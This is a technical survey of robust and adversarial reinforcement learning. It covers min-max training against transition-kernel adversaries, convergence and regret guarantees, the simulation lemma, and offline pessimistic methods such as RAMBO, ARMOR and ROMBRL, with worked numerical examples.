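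A single λ corresponds to a limit on the total discounted divergence along the process. For a fixed policy, the discounted frequencies of each combination of state, action and next state describe the adversary's choice. The return is linear in these frequencies and the total divergence is convex in them, so duality holds. Therefore, if V_λ is the max-min value of the penalised game without an entropy bonus, the best return a policy can guarantee under a total limit B is the maximum of V_λ − λB over λ. The maximising λ depends on B and on the whole decision problem.

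In the numerical case, a radius of log 10, or about 2.30, is also large enough for the adversary to make the bad outcome certain, whereas a penalty with any positive λ leaves the good outcome some probability.

For neural-network models, sometimes no penalty can reproduce the effect of a hard limit, even for one policy. Suppose the adversary can change a single weight by t, between 0 and 1, which lowers the return from 1 to 1 − t⁴ and incurs a penalty of λt². The adversary chooses t = 0 if λ is above 1 and t = 1 if λ is below 1. At λ = 1, both choices are optimal and anything in between is worse. With a hard limit of t ≤ 0.5 instead of the penalty, the adversary chooses t = 0.5, which it would not choose under any value of λ.

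## How does optimisation error enter, and can training reach an equilibrium?

Training stops at some policy π and some model parameters θ, and usually neither is a best response to the other. The two errors push the measured return J(π, θ) in opposite directions. An under-trained policy earns less than it could, which lowers the measured return. An under-trained adversary does less harm than it could, which raises it. By the definition of the adversary's deviation gain ε_θ,

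J(π, θ) = W(π) + ε_θ,

where W(π) is the policy's worst-case return. The return measured in training is therefore too high by exactly the adversary's error.

In the three-state example with γ = 0.9 and p anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, if the policy plays a₁ 80% of the time and the adversary has only reached p = 0.6, the measured return is 2.65, but the worst case, at p = 0.3, is 1.80. If only the policy keeps training, it moves to always playing a₁, which raises the measured return to 2.84 but lowers the worst case to 1.42. If only the adversary keeps training, the measured return falls to 1.80, although the policy is as robust as before.

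Wang and colleagues call the adversary's error the "response gap". Adversary updates are meant to reduce it, but a policy update can enlarge it again by changing which response is worst for the policy. In their game, where both players have an entropy bonus with weight α, the gap equals α times the divergence of the adversary's choices from that worst response, with each state weighted by how often the process visits it. A large divergence in a rarely visited state can therefore add to the gap but hardly appear in simulated episodes.

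### Testing a pair with fresh opponents

One can estimate the equilibrium gap by training a new adversary against the frozen policy and a new policy against the frozen adversary. If either training run fails to find a best response, the estimate is too low, so a small value doesn't prove that the pair is close to equilibrium.

Repeating the search for an adversary helps in estimating a policy's worst-case revenue. For their larger problems, Wang and colleagues freeze each policy, train five adversaries from different starting points, and report the mean revenue. The lowest of the five revenues would be a tighter upper bound on the true worst case, since no adversary can push revenue below it. The revenue under that adversary should be measured again on new episodes, because the lowest of several noisy averages tends to be too low.

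The smaller problems, where worst cases can be computed exactly, suggest how much error a search-based estimate can miss. For neural policies in the small shop example, the estimated shortfall from the regularised optimum was 0.01%, but the exact worst-case revenue was 2.5% below the best possible. In a small capacity-allocation problem, the figures were 0.00% and 1.0%. The entropy bonus may explain part of the difference, because only the first figure in each pair includes it. But tabular policies came within 0.1% of the true optimum, with exactly computed shortfalls of 0.08% and 0.19% in the regularised game. Unless the neural runs used a larger bonus, the searches probably missed most of the error.

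### Value iteration and its error bound

A real certificate is available for finite problems with a compact, convex, s-rectangular uncertainty set. Let T be the robust Bellman operator, v\* its fixed point, v an estimate of v\*, and ‖·‖ the largest absolute difference in any state. Since T shrinks differences by a factor of γ,

‖v\* − v‖ ≤ ‖Tv\* − Tv‖ + ‖Tv − v‖ ≤ γ‖v\* − v‖ + ‖Tv − v‖.

Hence ‖v\* − v‖ is at most ‖Tv − v‖/(1 − γ). We can compute this bound without knowing v\*, by applying T once and measuring how much the values change.

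A good value estimate also gives a good policy. Let π solve the one-step games defined by v, let v^π be its worst-case values, and let T^π be the version of T with the policy fixed at π, so that T^πv = Tv. If v is within ε of v\*, then

‖v\* − v^π‖ ≤ ‖Tv\* − Tv‖ + ‖T^πv − T^πv^π‖ ≤ γε + γ(ε + ‖v\* − v^π‖).

Rearranging gives the bound quoted earlier from Grand-Clément's notes, that the policy's loss is at most 2εγ/(1 − γ). To guarantee a policy within 0.1 of optimal, the last change in the values must be below about 0.0006 when γ = 0.9, and below about 0.000005 when γ = 0.99.

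The bound can be very loose. In the three-state example, applying T once to a vector of zeros gives a value of 1 at G and 0 elsewhere. The largest error is 2.37, so the bound on the loss is 42.6, more than four times the largest possible return. Yet the policy computed from these values is the fair coin, which is exactly optimal.

If a solver finds the value of each one-step game only to within δ, every round adds at most δ of new error, and the total settles at no more than δ/(1 − γ). Robust policy iteration, which alternates between computing the current policy's worst-case values and improving the policy, also multiplies the error by at most γ per round. Each round takes more computation because it solves a full Markov decision process for the adversary. Grand-Clément also proves that a policy cannot get stuck at a suboptimal solution. If it is suboptimal from at least one starting state,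 changing its action probabilities in a single state can raise its worst-case value from some starting state without lowering it from any other.

### Why gradient steps can go in circles

These methods update every state in every round, which is impractical for large problems. Deep reinforcement learning instead adjusts both players' parameters by gradient steps, which can fail to reach the equilibrium even when it is obvious.

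The standard example is f(x, y) = xy. The policy player picks x between −1 and 1 to maximise the product, the adversary picks y from the same range to minimise it, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The three-state example with p anywhere from 0 to 1 is the same game with the variables and return shifted and rescaled. If the policy plays a₁ with probability (1 + x)/2 and the adversary sets p = (1 + y)/2, the return is 2.37(1 + xy).

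With step size η, simultaneous gradient steps give

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ηyₜ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − ηxₜ.

Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so the pair spirals outwards until it reaches the limits. With η = 0.1, the pair circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and is 64% further away after 100. A smaller step slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. If the players take turns instead, the pair follows a closed loop. If each player jumps to its exact best response in turn, x and y switch between −1 and 1 forever. In the three-state example, the policy would swing between favouring a₁ and a₂, and its worst-case return would depend on when training stopped.

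Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, show gradient steps failing on this game and describe Pinto and colleagues' robot training as an approximation of the same process. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that gradient steps and simultaneous best responses were slow or unstable on control tasks. In their game, however, the model player tries to fit the data, not to hurt the policy.

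Regularisation can turn the spiral inwards, but towards the equilibrium of the regularised game rather than the original game. Suppose each player is penalised by half the squared distance from a reference point. If the reference is x = 1, y = 0, the equilibrium moves to x = 0.5, y = −0.5. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes this bias by using each round's solution as the next round's reference. The second round then gives x = 0, y = −0.5, and every round shrinks the distance to the true equilibrium by a factor of about 0.71.

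### Learning against a best-responding adversary

Another approach treats the players differently. In round t, the adversary plays a best response θₜ to the current policy πₜ. The policy player learns from all the rounds so far and tries to keep its regret low. Its regret after T rounds is

R_T = max over π of Σₜ J(π, θₜ) − Σₜ J(πₜ, θₜ),

the amount by which the best fixed policy would have beaten the policies actually used.

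Let π̄ and θ̄ be the averages over the T rounds. If the return is convex in θ, then

max over π of J(π, θ̄) ≤ max over π of (1/T)Σₜ J(π, θₜ) = (1/T)Σₜ J(πₜ, θₜ) + R_T/T.

If the return is also concave in π, then

min over θ of J(π̄, θ) ≥ (1/T)Σₜ min over θ of J(πₜ, θ) = (1/T)Σₜ J(πₜ, θₜ).

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the equilibrium gap of the average pair is at most R_T/T. If each θₜ is only within δₜ of a best response, the bound increases by the average of the δₜ.

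Follow-the-regularised-leader is a common method for keeping regret low. Each round, it chooses the policy that maximises total return against all past θₜ minus a regularisation term, which keeps successive policies close together. If returns are concave in the policy and change at a bounded rate with it, R_T grows no faster than √T. The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, and halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

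A simpler learner on f(x, y) = xy illustrates the idea. The policy x starts at 1 and takes gradient steps of 0.1, while the adversary always best-responds. Since y is −1 whenever x is positive, x falls to zero in ten rounds and then stays within 0.1 of it. The adversary's choice keeps switching between −1 and 1, so the latest pair has a gap of about 1 even though the policy is nearly optimal. The average of y tends to zero, so the average, unlike the latest choice, can certify that the policy is nearly optimal.

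With exact best responses, averaging is also unnecessary. Each J(πₜ, θₜ) is then the worst-case return of πₜ, and the best fixed policy in the regret formula has an average return of at least the max-min value. At least one policy in the run is therefore within R_T/T of optimal, and the policy with the highest return against its own best response meets this bound. This step doesn't require convexity or concavity, although keeping regret low usually does. With imperfect responses, the same selection rule may favour a policy only because the search for its worst case failed.

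### Averaging policies

As the five-state example showed, the average policy π̄ can be bad even when every πₜ is good, because the return is generally not concave in the action probabilities.

Averaging network weights is different again, because the averaged network can behave unlike any of the originals. Suppose a small network scores a₁ by the product of two weights, and a high score makes a₁ almost certain. Weights of (3, 3) and (−3, −3) both give a score of 9 and hence the same policy. Their average, (0, 0), gives a score of 0, so the policy chooses each of the two actions with probability 1/2.

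The argument works if the agent averages the T policies by drawing one at the start of each episode and following it to the end. The expected return is then exactly the average of the individual returns, so the second inequality holds without concavity. Drawing one θₜ per episode does the same for the adversary. But the guarantee covers only the expected return over the draw, and the adversary must not know which policy was drawn. Yu and colleagues also point out that, in practice, one must store the past policies or train another network to imitate their average.

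### Following the adversary's response

In the leader-follower (Stackelberg) game described earlier, the policy player maximises F(π) = J(π, θ\*(π)), where θ\*(π) is the adversary's reply. Changing π affects F both directly and through the reply:

dF/dπ = ∂J/∂π + (dθ\*/dπ)ᵀ ∂J/∂θ, evaluated at θ = θ\*(π).

If the reply minimises a smooth function g(π, θ) and is not at the edge of the allowed set, differentiating the condition ∂g/∂θ = 0 gives

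dθ\*/dπ = −(∂²g/∂θ²)⁻¹ ∂²g/∂θ∂π.

The second derivatives take a lot of computation for large networks. In practice, Rajeswaran and colleagues drop the second term of dF/dπ, approximate the follower's response with many gradient steps, and update the leader slowly.

Dropping the second term does no harm in an exactly zero-sum game, because g = J and ∂J/∂θ is zero at such a reply. The term matters when the players' objectives differ, for example when only the adversary's objective includes the penalty for leaving the learned model. Suppose the policy's return is x(1 + y), while the adversary minimises x(1 + y) + y²/2. The adversary replies with y = −x, so the return is x(1 − x), which peaks at 0.25 when x = 0.5. Without the second term, the gradient is 1 − x, which pushes x up to 1, where the return is zero.

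The formula also assumes that the reply is unique and changes smoothly. For f(x, y) = xy, the reply jumps from 1 to −1 as x passes through zero, so its derivative does not exist at the solution.

Alternating training, in which the adversary learns a fresh reply after each policy update, also needs more samples, about twice the usual number according to Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, instead computes a regularised adversary, which distorts what the policy observes, directly from the policy's value estimates. The exponential tilt likewise uses value estimates to compute an adversary that changes transition probabilities. Neither adversary needs separate training, but errors in the value estimates become errors in its reply.

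### Which guarantees survive neural networks?

| Method | What the proof guarantees | Main conditions | With neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust value or policy iteration | Error shrinks by a factor of γ per round | Finite problem; compact, convex, s-rectangular set | Lost unless value errors stay small in every state |
| Natural policy steps with entropy (Wang and colleagues) | The latest pair approaches the regularised equilibrium | Tables; accurate estimates at every reachable decision | Kept only if each update stays close to the tabular one |
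| Repeated regularisation (Yu and colleagues) | An exact equilibrium in the limit | Finite zero-sum game; exact solution in every round | No guarantee |
| Low-regret policy against best responses | Gap of average play is at most R_T/T | Return concave in π and convex in θ; exact best responses | Lost in general |
| Leader-follower gradients | Usually a local solution | Unique, smooth reply | Local at best |

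Some proofs replace concavity with gradient domination, the property that a policy is optimal if no small change can improve it. For a single fixed kernel, tabular policies have this property if the process can start in any state. A follow-the-regularised-leader policy maximises the total return over several kernels, which need not have this property. Wang and colleagues note that the convergence of the kind of training Pinto and colleagues use is understood for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

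Wang and colleagues' method starts from a fixed stock that only runs down, so the usual assumption that every state gets regular visits fails. An ordinary gradient step weights each state by how often the process visits it, and a natural gradient step rescales the update to cancel this weight. In an example with ten products and ten periods, once training is near equilibrium, the slowest part of the adversary's error shrinks at most 2/92,378 times as fast under ordinary steps as under natural ones. Natural gradient steps still require more episodes as the rarest reachable decision becomes rarer.

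### A policy trained against environment parameters

So and colleagues train a policy to keep a system out of unsafe states for every θ in a given range, where θ can set the starting state, the dynamics and the definition of "unsafe". The return is 0 if the system stays safe and −1 if it fails. The policy observes θ, so it can treat each θ as a separate problem. It then makes no difference whether the policy or θ is chosen first, and an exact equilibrium exists, but finding it is hard.

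If even one θ is impossible, such as a car approaching an icy bend too fast to hold the road, every policy has a worst case of −1 and all policies tie. Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE) therefore limits the adversary to parameters that some policy can handle. The dynamics are deterministic, so a single safe run proves that a parameter is feasible, while a failure may only mean that the policy is poor. A feasibility classifier trains on an equal mix of previously solved parameters and recent runs. If the two sources are equally dense at a solved parameter, the classifier's ideal score there is (1 + s)/2, where s is the current policy's success rate. This score is never below the threshold of 0.5, so the adversary can still pick that parameter if the policy later fails on it.

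This also solves half of the certification problem, because the best achievable return is known to be 0 for every solved parameter. In the experiments, "safe" means safe for up to 1,000 steps in most tasks. PAIRED, an earlier method, estimates the best achievable return by training a second policy. If both policies fail on a hard but feasible parameter, the estimated room for improvement is zero, so the parameter gets no further training.

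Finding the policy's worst parameter is still difficult. FGE picks the candidate with the lowest predicted chance of success, so it can miss a rare failure. Random testing can too. In one test environment, only 0.01% of starting positions fall in a narrow, difficult region. If a policy always fails there and nowhere else, 1,000 random tests will find no failure about 90% of the time.

The convergence proof for FGE is the regret argument given earlier. It assumes exact best responses, a return that is concave in the policy and convex in θ, and a policy that follows the regularised leader. The algorithm departs from these assumptions. For a deterministic policy, the return jumps between 0 and −1, so it does not change at a bounded rate. The regret theorem assumes one fixed regulariser, but the practical update re-centres it on the current policy every round. Only 10% of training episodes use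 the stored worst-case parameters to which the proof applies, while 88% explore parameters that the classifier marks as infeasible and 2% come from the original distribution.

So and colleagues also tested the approach on small games. On f(x, y) = xy, their update approached the equilibrium, though more slowly when each step used only one stored parameter. In a game that violates the convexity assumptions, it converged no matter how few random candidates the adversary could search. However, convergence is easier in that game because every policy close to zero is safe against all θ, so the adversary cannot push a policy away once it gets there. Removing the stored worst-case parameters from the full method made training unstable in one environment, which suggests that training against them helps even where the theorem does not apply. So and colleagues describe proving convergence for the method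 as they run it as an open problem.

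## How does error in the learned model enter?

Even a policy from an exact equilibrium is trained against kernels built around the learned model P̂. The true environment has a different kernel, P°, so the policy's return there may be lower than its return in the training game.

### From wrong probabilities to wrong returns

Take any policy π, and let V° and V̂ be its value functions under P° and P̂. If the rewards are known and depend only on the current state and action, the two values of a state can differ only through what happens next:

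V°(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ {[P°(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)]V̂(s′) + P°(s′|s,a)[V°(s′) − V̂(s′)]}.

The first term in the braces is the effect of one wrong transition. The second is the same difference in values, one step later.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the most by which their probabilities for any event can differ. Let β be the largest such distance between P° and P̂ at any state-action pair. Values lie between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so one wrong transition changes the expected next value by at most βR_max/(1 − γ). If Δ is the largest difference between V° and V̂ in any state, then

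Δ ≤ γβR_max/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and therefore Δ ≤ γβR_max/(1 − γ)².

This result is the simulation lemma. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a single wrong transition can affect all later rewards, and the other because the model can be wrong again at every step. Rajeswaran and colleagues prove a version with an extra factor of 2 that also covers negative rewards. Pinsker's inequality, β ≤ √(ε_m/2), then gives a bound in terms of ε_m, the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence of P° from P̂.

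In the three-state example with γ = 0.9, the true value of p is 0.3 but the learned model has p = 0.6, so it overstates the return of "always a₁" by 1.42. Here β is 0.3, so the lemma's bound on the difference is 27, although no return can exceed 10.

Applying the first equation repeatedly gives the exact difference in return instead of a bound. For each state-action pair, multiply the discounted number of visits in the true environment by γ and by the error in the expected next value, then sum over all pairs. The process visits s₀ every second step, so there are 1/(1 − γ²) = 5.26 discounted visits. Each contributes 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 to the difference, because G is worth only 1 more than B, and the total is 1.42. The lemma is loose here because it assumes an error at every step and a gap of 10 between the values of the best and worst next states.

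Other problems come much closer to the bound. Suppose a process earns 1 per step until it falls into a dead state that pays nothing. In reality it never falls, but in the model it falls with probability 0.01 at each step. With γ = 0.9 the returns are 10 and 9.17, a difference of 0.83, and the lemma allows 0.9. In 2024 Sam Lobel and Ronald Parr proved a tight form of the lemma,

b = γβR_max/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − β))],

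which this example attains exactly.

### When the model ranks policies wrongly

If no policy's return differs by more than b between the model and reality, the policy that is best in the model has a real return within 2b of the best achievable. The gap can reach 2b because the model can overestimate the return of the policy it favors by b and underestimate that of the truly best policy by b. Choosing the right policy, though, depends on whether the model ranks policies correctly.

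*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two kernels as exploitable if some policy π has a strictly higher return than another policy π′ under one kernel and a strictly lower return under the other. The main theorem assumes finitely many states, all reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with all sufficiently small changes to that policy. Two kernels are then exploitable on this set unless the policies have the same ranking by return under both kernels or all have the same return under one of them.

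The title is therefore slightly stronger than the theorem. In the three-state example, a model with p = 0.6 is badly wrong if the true value is 0.9, but choosing a₁ with higher probability raises the return under both kernels, so they are not exploitable. If the true value is 0.3, the same change raises the return under the model and lowers it under the true kernel, so the two are exploitable.

The proof compares how the two returns change as the policy changes. If a small change raises one return and lowers the other, the policies before and after the change form an exploiting pair. If no such change exists, the two returns always rise and fall together. Because each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, they must then rank all policies in the set the same way.

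Restricting attention to good policies does not help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed positive distance of optimal. It also covers the set of policies that are nearly deterministic in every state, but not finite sets, such as the set of deterministic policies. Two kernels may be unexploitable on a finite set without ranking its policies identically, but no known condition guarantees that such a pair exists.

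A reversal can of course be too small to matter. Suppose each kernel prefers a different policy by more than ε. The two preferences then add up to more than 2ε, but two policies whose returns each differ by at most b between kernels can produce a total of at most 2b. So no reversal larger than b is possible. With rewards between 0 and 1, solving b ≤ ε for the discount factor gives the paper's "safe horizon":

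1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/β)].

For ε = 1 and β = 0.01, the right-hand side is 11, so γ can be at most about 0.909. Reducing β to 0.001 extends the horizon to only about 33.

### Fitting the model where the policy goes

The simulation lemma requires a small error at every state-action pair, which is rarely possible and often unnecessary. A walking robot, for example, doesn't need to predict accurately every way it might crash. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore set up a game in which the model has to be accurate only at the state-action pairs the current policy visits. The policy player maximises J(π, P̂). The model player minimises the average divergence of P° from P̂ over the pairs that π visits in the true environment.

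This model player is not an adversary, so the game is general-sum, and the earlier proof that a small equilibrium gap implies a good worst case does not apply. The two players' deviation gains cannot be added, because one is in units of return and the other is a divergence.

Their theorem bounds the shortfall in the true environment. Let π\* be the best policy there. Suppose π is within ε_π of the best return in the model, and the average divergence under π is at most ε_fit at every time step. Then

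J(π\*, P°) − J(π, P°) ≤ ε_π + 2γR_max√ε_fit/(1 − γ)² + [2R_max/(1 − γ)]·TV(ν, ν̂),

where ν and ν̂ are the discounted shares of visits that π\* makes to each state-action pair in the true environment and in the model, and TV is the total variation distance. The proof splits the shortfall into three differences:

[J(π\*, P°) − J(π\*, P̂)] + [J(π\*, P̂) − J(π, P̂)] + [J(π, P̂) − J(π, P°)].

The middle difference is at most ε_π, the policy player's optimisation error.

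The last term is the model's error about the learned policy. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which turns an average divergence of ε_fit into an average total variation distance of at most √ε_fit. After t steps, the distributions over states in the model and in reality can differ by up to t times that amount, and the discounted sum of these differences again produces 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, keeping this term below 1 requires ε_fit below about 0.00003. Assuming non-negative rewards and using the sharper form of Pinsker's inequality would together shrink the term by a factor of 2.8.

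The first difference is the shift term, which better optimization by either player does not reduce. It is large when the best policy visits state-action pairs where the current policy collects no data, because nothing corrects the model there. Suppose that in the three-state example a₁ reaches G with probability 0.6 and a₂ with probability 0.9, but the model gives a₂ a probability of 0.4. If the policy always plays a₁, the model fits the policy's data perfectly and the policy is optimal in the model. The pair is an exact equilibrium with ε_π = ε_fit = 0, yet the policy earns 2.84 when 4.26 is possible. The shift term is 4.74, so the bound holds but is not tight.

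Rajeswaran and colleagues regard this term as a consequence of the exploration problem, and note that model-free methods have a similar term. They suggest starting episodes from a wide range of states so that the policy's own data cover more of the state space, which requires collecting new data.

### Pessimism and coverage

Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset, so they cannot go back and check a tempting but unfamiliar action. An adversary gives them another way to handle it. Let 𝓜 be the set of kernels that fit the data well enough, and let π̂ maximise the worst-case return W(π) over that set. If 𝓜 contains P°, then for any comparison policy π†

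J(π†, P°) − J(π̂, P°) ≤ J(π†, P°) − W(π̂) ≤ J(π†, P°) − W(π†).

The first step holds because the true return of π̂ is at least its worst-case return over 𝓜, and the second because no policy has a higher worst-case return than π̂. The final expression does not contain π̂, so it depends on how far the return of π† under a kernel in 𝓜 can fall below its true return, and not on how well the data cover the states that π̂ visits.

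The simulation lemma bounds that amount by the model error at the pairs π† visits in reality. The data control the error only at the pairs in the dataset, so a coverage coefficient has to connect the two:

K(π†) is the maximum, over models P in the class, of the average of TV(P, P°)² over the state-action pairs that π† visits, divided by its average over the data distribution, where TV is the total variation distance.

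If π† visits a pair 20% of the time and the data contain it 1% of the time, that pair can contribute a ratio of up to 20. The shortfall grows with the square root of K, so a ratio of 20 can increase it by a factor of about 4.5. The coefficient can be far smaller than the ratio of visits. In the three-state example with a single p, data from "always a₁" determine p and therefore the effect of a₂, so the coefficient for "always a₂" is 1 even though the dataset never contains a₂.

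RAMBO, Rigter and colleagues' algorithm, addresses a problem of this kind. It first fits a model to the data by maximum likelihood. The adversary may then choose any model whose squared total variation distance from the fitted one, averaged over the dataset, is at most ξ. State-action pairs absent from the dataset do not count toward this average, so the adversary can make the model as bad for the policy as possible there.

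They cite a "probably approximately correct" guarantee for this problem by Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun. It assumes realisability, meaning that the learner's class of models contains the true kernel. With probability at least 1 − δ, the exact solution then falls short of any policy π† by at most a constant times

[√K(π†)/(1 − γ)²]·√(G + log(c/δ)/n),

where n is the number of recorded transitions, c is a constant, and G collects terms for the size of the model class and of the adversary's set. The error shrinks as 1/√n if G shrinks as 1/n. With high probability, the policy's worst-case return is also a lower bound on its true return.

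RAMBO itself only approximates this solution. It lowers the policy's value by moving the model's parameters θ against the gradient

E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))·∇ log P_θ(s′, r|s,a)].

The first bracket is positive when the outcome is better than expected, so each step makes such outcomes less likely and worse-than-expected outcomes more likely. The guarantee covers the exact max-min policy but not a policy found by alternating gradient steps.

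### Measuring against a policy already in use

Being pessimistic about everything can make a new policy worse than the one it replaces. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reference policy π_ref, such as an existing controller, and let the adversary attack only the improvement over it. Their method, ARMOR, solves

max over π of min over P in 𝓜 of [J(π, P) − J(π_ref, P)],

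where 𝓜 contains the models whose fitting loss on the data is within α of the lowest in the class.

Choosing π = π_ref makes the bracket zero under every model, so the max-min value is at least zero. The learned policy is therefore guaranteed to perform at least as well as π_ref if 𝓜 contains the true model. This argument needs no data about π_ref, but the learner must be able to choose π_ref. It also holds for every α above a threshold that does not grow with the dataset, so the guarantee still holds if a user sets α too high, although the policy may improve less on π_ref.

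Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The dataset contains only moves to the left, but the reference policy always goes right. An ordinary pessimistic algorithm avoids the right side because it is unknown. In ARMOR, the adversary can pick a model in which going right earns a high reward, and the learner then has to go right too to avoid doing worse than the reference policy.

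In exchange, relative pessimism gives up some worst-case protection. In the three-state example with p between 0.3 and 0.9, if the reference policy is "always a₁", every other policy performs worse than the reference when p = 0.9. ARMOR's objective therefore selects "always a₁", even though the fair coin has a better worst case (2.37 against 1.42).

With α set to a constant times log(|class|/δ), where |class| is the number of models, ARMOR's shortfall from any policy π† is at most of order

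[√K(π†) + √K(π_ref)]·[V_max/(1 − γ)]·√(log(|class|/δ)/n),

where V_max is the largest possible value. This second guarantee, unlike the first, does need data that cover the reference policy. If π_ref is the policy that collected the data, its coefficient is 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that the bound then almost matches Uehara and Sun's.

### How much does more data help?

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, treat the policy as the leader and the model as the follower. Their method, ROMBRL, limits the model's average divergence from the maximum-likelihood fit, over the dataset, to a radius ρ. If the resulting set Φ contains the true model with high probability and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exact solution falls short of any policy π† by at most

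[√K(π†)/(1 − γ)²]·√(4ρ + c[√(L/n) + L/n]), with L = log(2|Φ|/δ).

Even if ρ shrinks as 1/n, the term √(L/n) is under another square root, so the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for ARMOR's bound.

The slower rate seems to be an artifact of the proof. Chen and colleagues bound the variance of the squared model error by 1, but because the squared error lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most its mean. Using this tighter bound in the same concentration inequality replaces √(L/n) + L/n with a term of order L/n, which improves the rate to 1/√n.

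The choice of ρ is harder to repair. For problems with finitely many states, Chen and colleagues prove that a radius of roughly the number of distinct state-action pairs in the data, divided by n, is large enough, up to logarithmic factors and the number of possible outcomes. They prove a similar result for continuous problems with Gaussian models, but it assumes that the number of samples at every recorded pair grows without limit. Continuous data rarely contain the same pair twice, so the number of distinct pairs is about n and the formula gives a radius that doesn't shrink as n grows.

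Their policy update also accounts for how the worst-case model and its penalty weight λ change with the policy. If the adversary's response is exact, unique and smooth, this correction is zero, as it is in a zero-sum game without a limit on the adversary. This is because the response can only move along the boundary of Φ, and at the worst-case model the return does not change to first order along that boundary. Any benefit from the correction must therefore come from inexact responses.

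Chen and colleagues also consider two lemmas incorrect in Uehara and Sun's analysis of CPPO-LR, an algorithm with a similar objective. Their objection alone does not show whether the theorem quoted for RAMBO is affected.

### When the target is itself a worst case

For RAMBO, ARMOR and ROMBRL, the adversary's set represents uncertainty about one true environment. Sometimes the environment may also change after training, and the goal is to optimize worst-case performance over a set of transition kernels around the one that produced the data. An error in the learned model then shifts the whole set.

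Li and colleagues study this problem with a simulator that returns a sample from any state-action pair on request. They draw N samples per pair, build an empirical model and pass it to a solver for the equilibrium. Their main assumption is that the set of allowed perturbations changes gradually. If the transition probabilities move by some amount, every allowed perturbation has a counterpart in the new set at most κ times that amount away. For sets based on total variation distance, κ = 2 is enough. With H steps per episode, at most D states at each step, S states in all and A actions, a policy within ε of the best worst case requires

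N ≥ 8(1 + κ)²H⁴D·log(8SA/δ)/ε².

With ten steps, ten states at each step, two actions and κ = 2, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 out of a possible 10 with 95% confidence takes about 75 million samples per pair. If the perturbations are fixed in advance and independent across pairs, a sharper theorem reduces this to about 830,000. Any solver error also counts toward ε, so a solver error of ε/2 leaves only half of ε for model error and quadruples the number of samples.

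Access to every state-action pair matters more in robust reinforcement learning than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because a perturbation may lead the agent to states that the simulator never reaches. An agent that learns only from simulated episodes cannot learn what happens in those states.

Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work from recorded episodes instead. Their objective takes one minimum over the kernels that fit the data and another over the perturbations of each kernel. Suppose that in the three-state example the data place p between 0.55 and 0.65, and the environment may later shift p by up to 0.1 either way. The policy must then guard against every p from 0.45 to 0.75. The best choice is the fair coin, which guarantees a return of 2.37, whereas "always a₁" guarantees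 only 2.13. If the policy had to guard against only one of the two sources of uncertainty, the coin would never be the better choice.

The theorem assumes sa-rectangular perturbation sets and a model class containing the kernel that generated the data. The dataset must cover the states that the best robust policy visits under every perturbed kernel. The coverage coefficient can be infinite if a perturbation within a total variation limit can make a state reachable that was unreachable under the original kernel. A limit on the divergence from the original kernel rules out such transitions, but the bound then contains a factor of exp(H/κ′), where κ′ is a constant from a regularity condition. For H = 10 and κ′ = 1, this factor is about 22,000.

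| Guarantee | Target problem | Comparison policy | What the data must cover | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMBO (Rigter and colleagues) | True environment | Any policy | The comparison policy | 1/√n in transitions, if G shrinks as 1/n |
| ARMOR (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | True environment | Any policy | The comparison and reference policies | 1/√n in transitions |
| ROMBRL (Chen and colleagues) | True environment | Any policy | The comparison policy | n^(−1/4) in transitions, if ρ shrinks as 1/n |
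| Mismatched simulator (Li and colleagues) | Worst case | Best robust policy | Every state-action pair | 1/√N in samples per pair |
| Double pessimism (Blanchet and colleagues) | Worst case | Best robust policy | That policy under every perturbation | 1/√n in episodes |

### When the true kernel lies outside the adversary's class

All the guarantees for the true environment depend on the adversary's set containing P°. If it doesn't, a policy's worst-case return over the set may exceed its true return. Suppose the set in the three-state example runs from p = 0.6 to p = 0.9, but the true value is 0.3. The max-min policy is "always a₁", which has a worst-case return of 2.84 over the set but a true return of 1.42. Relative pessimism fails in the same way. With "always a₂" as the reference, ARMOR's objective also selects "always a₁", which improves on the reference by at least 0.95 for every p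 in the set. At the true value, it earns 1.89 less than the reference.

The set can exclude P° for two reasons, which need different remedies. If the set is too small, the designer can raise ξ, α or ρ, but this makes the policy more cautious and the bound weaker. If the model class is too small, no setting of the network's weights reproduces the true transitions, and raising ξ, α or ρ only adds more wrong models.

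A weaker guarantee survives if some kernel P̃ in the set is close to P°. Let b now be the simulation lemma's bound for that pair. The true return of π̂ is at least W(π̂) − b, and the same argument as before gives

J(π†, P°) − J(π̂, P°) ≤ 2b + the maximum, over P in 𝓜, of [J(π†, P̃) − J(π†, P)].

More data can shrink the last term but not 2b. The condition on P̃ is also stricter than coverage of π†, because P̃ has to be accurate wherever the learned policy goes, which isn't known in advance.

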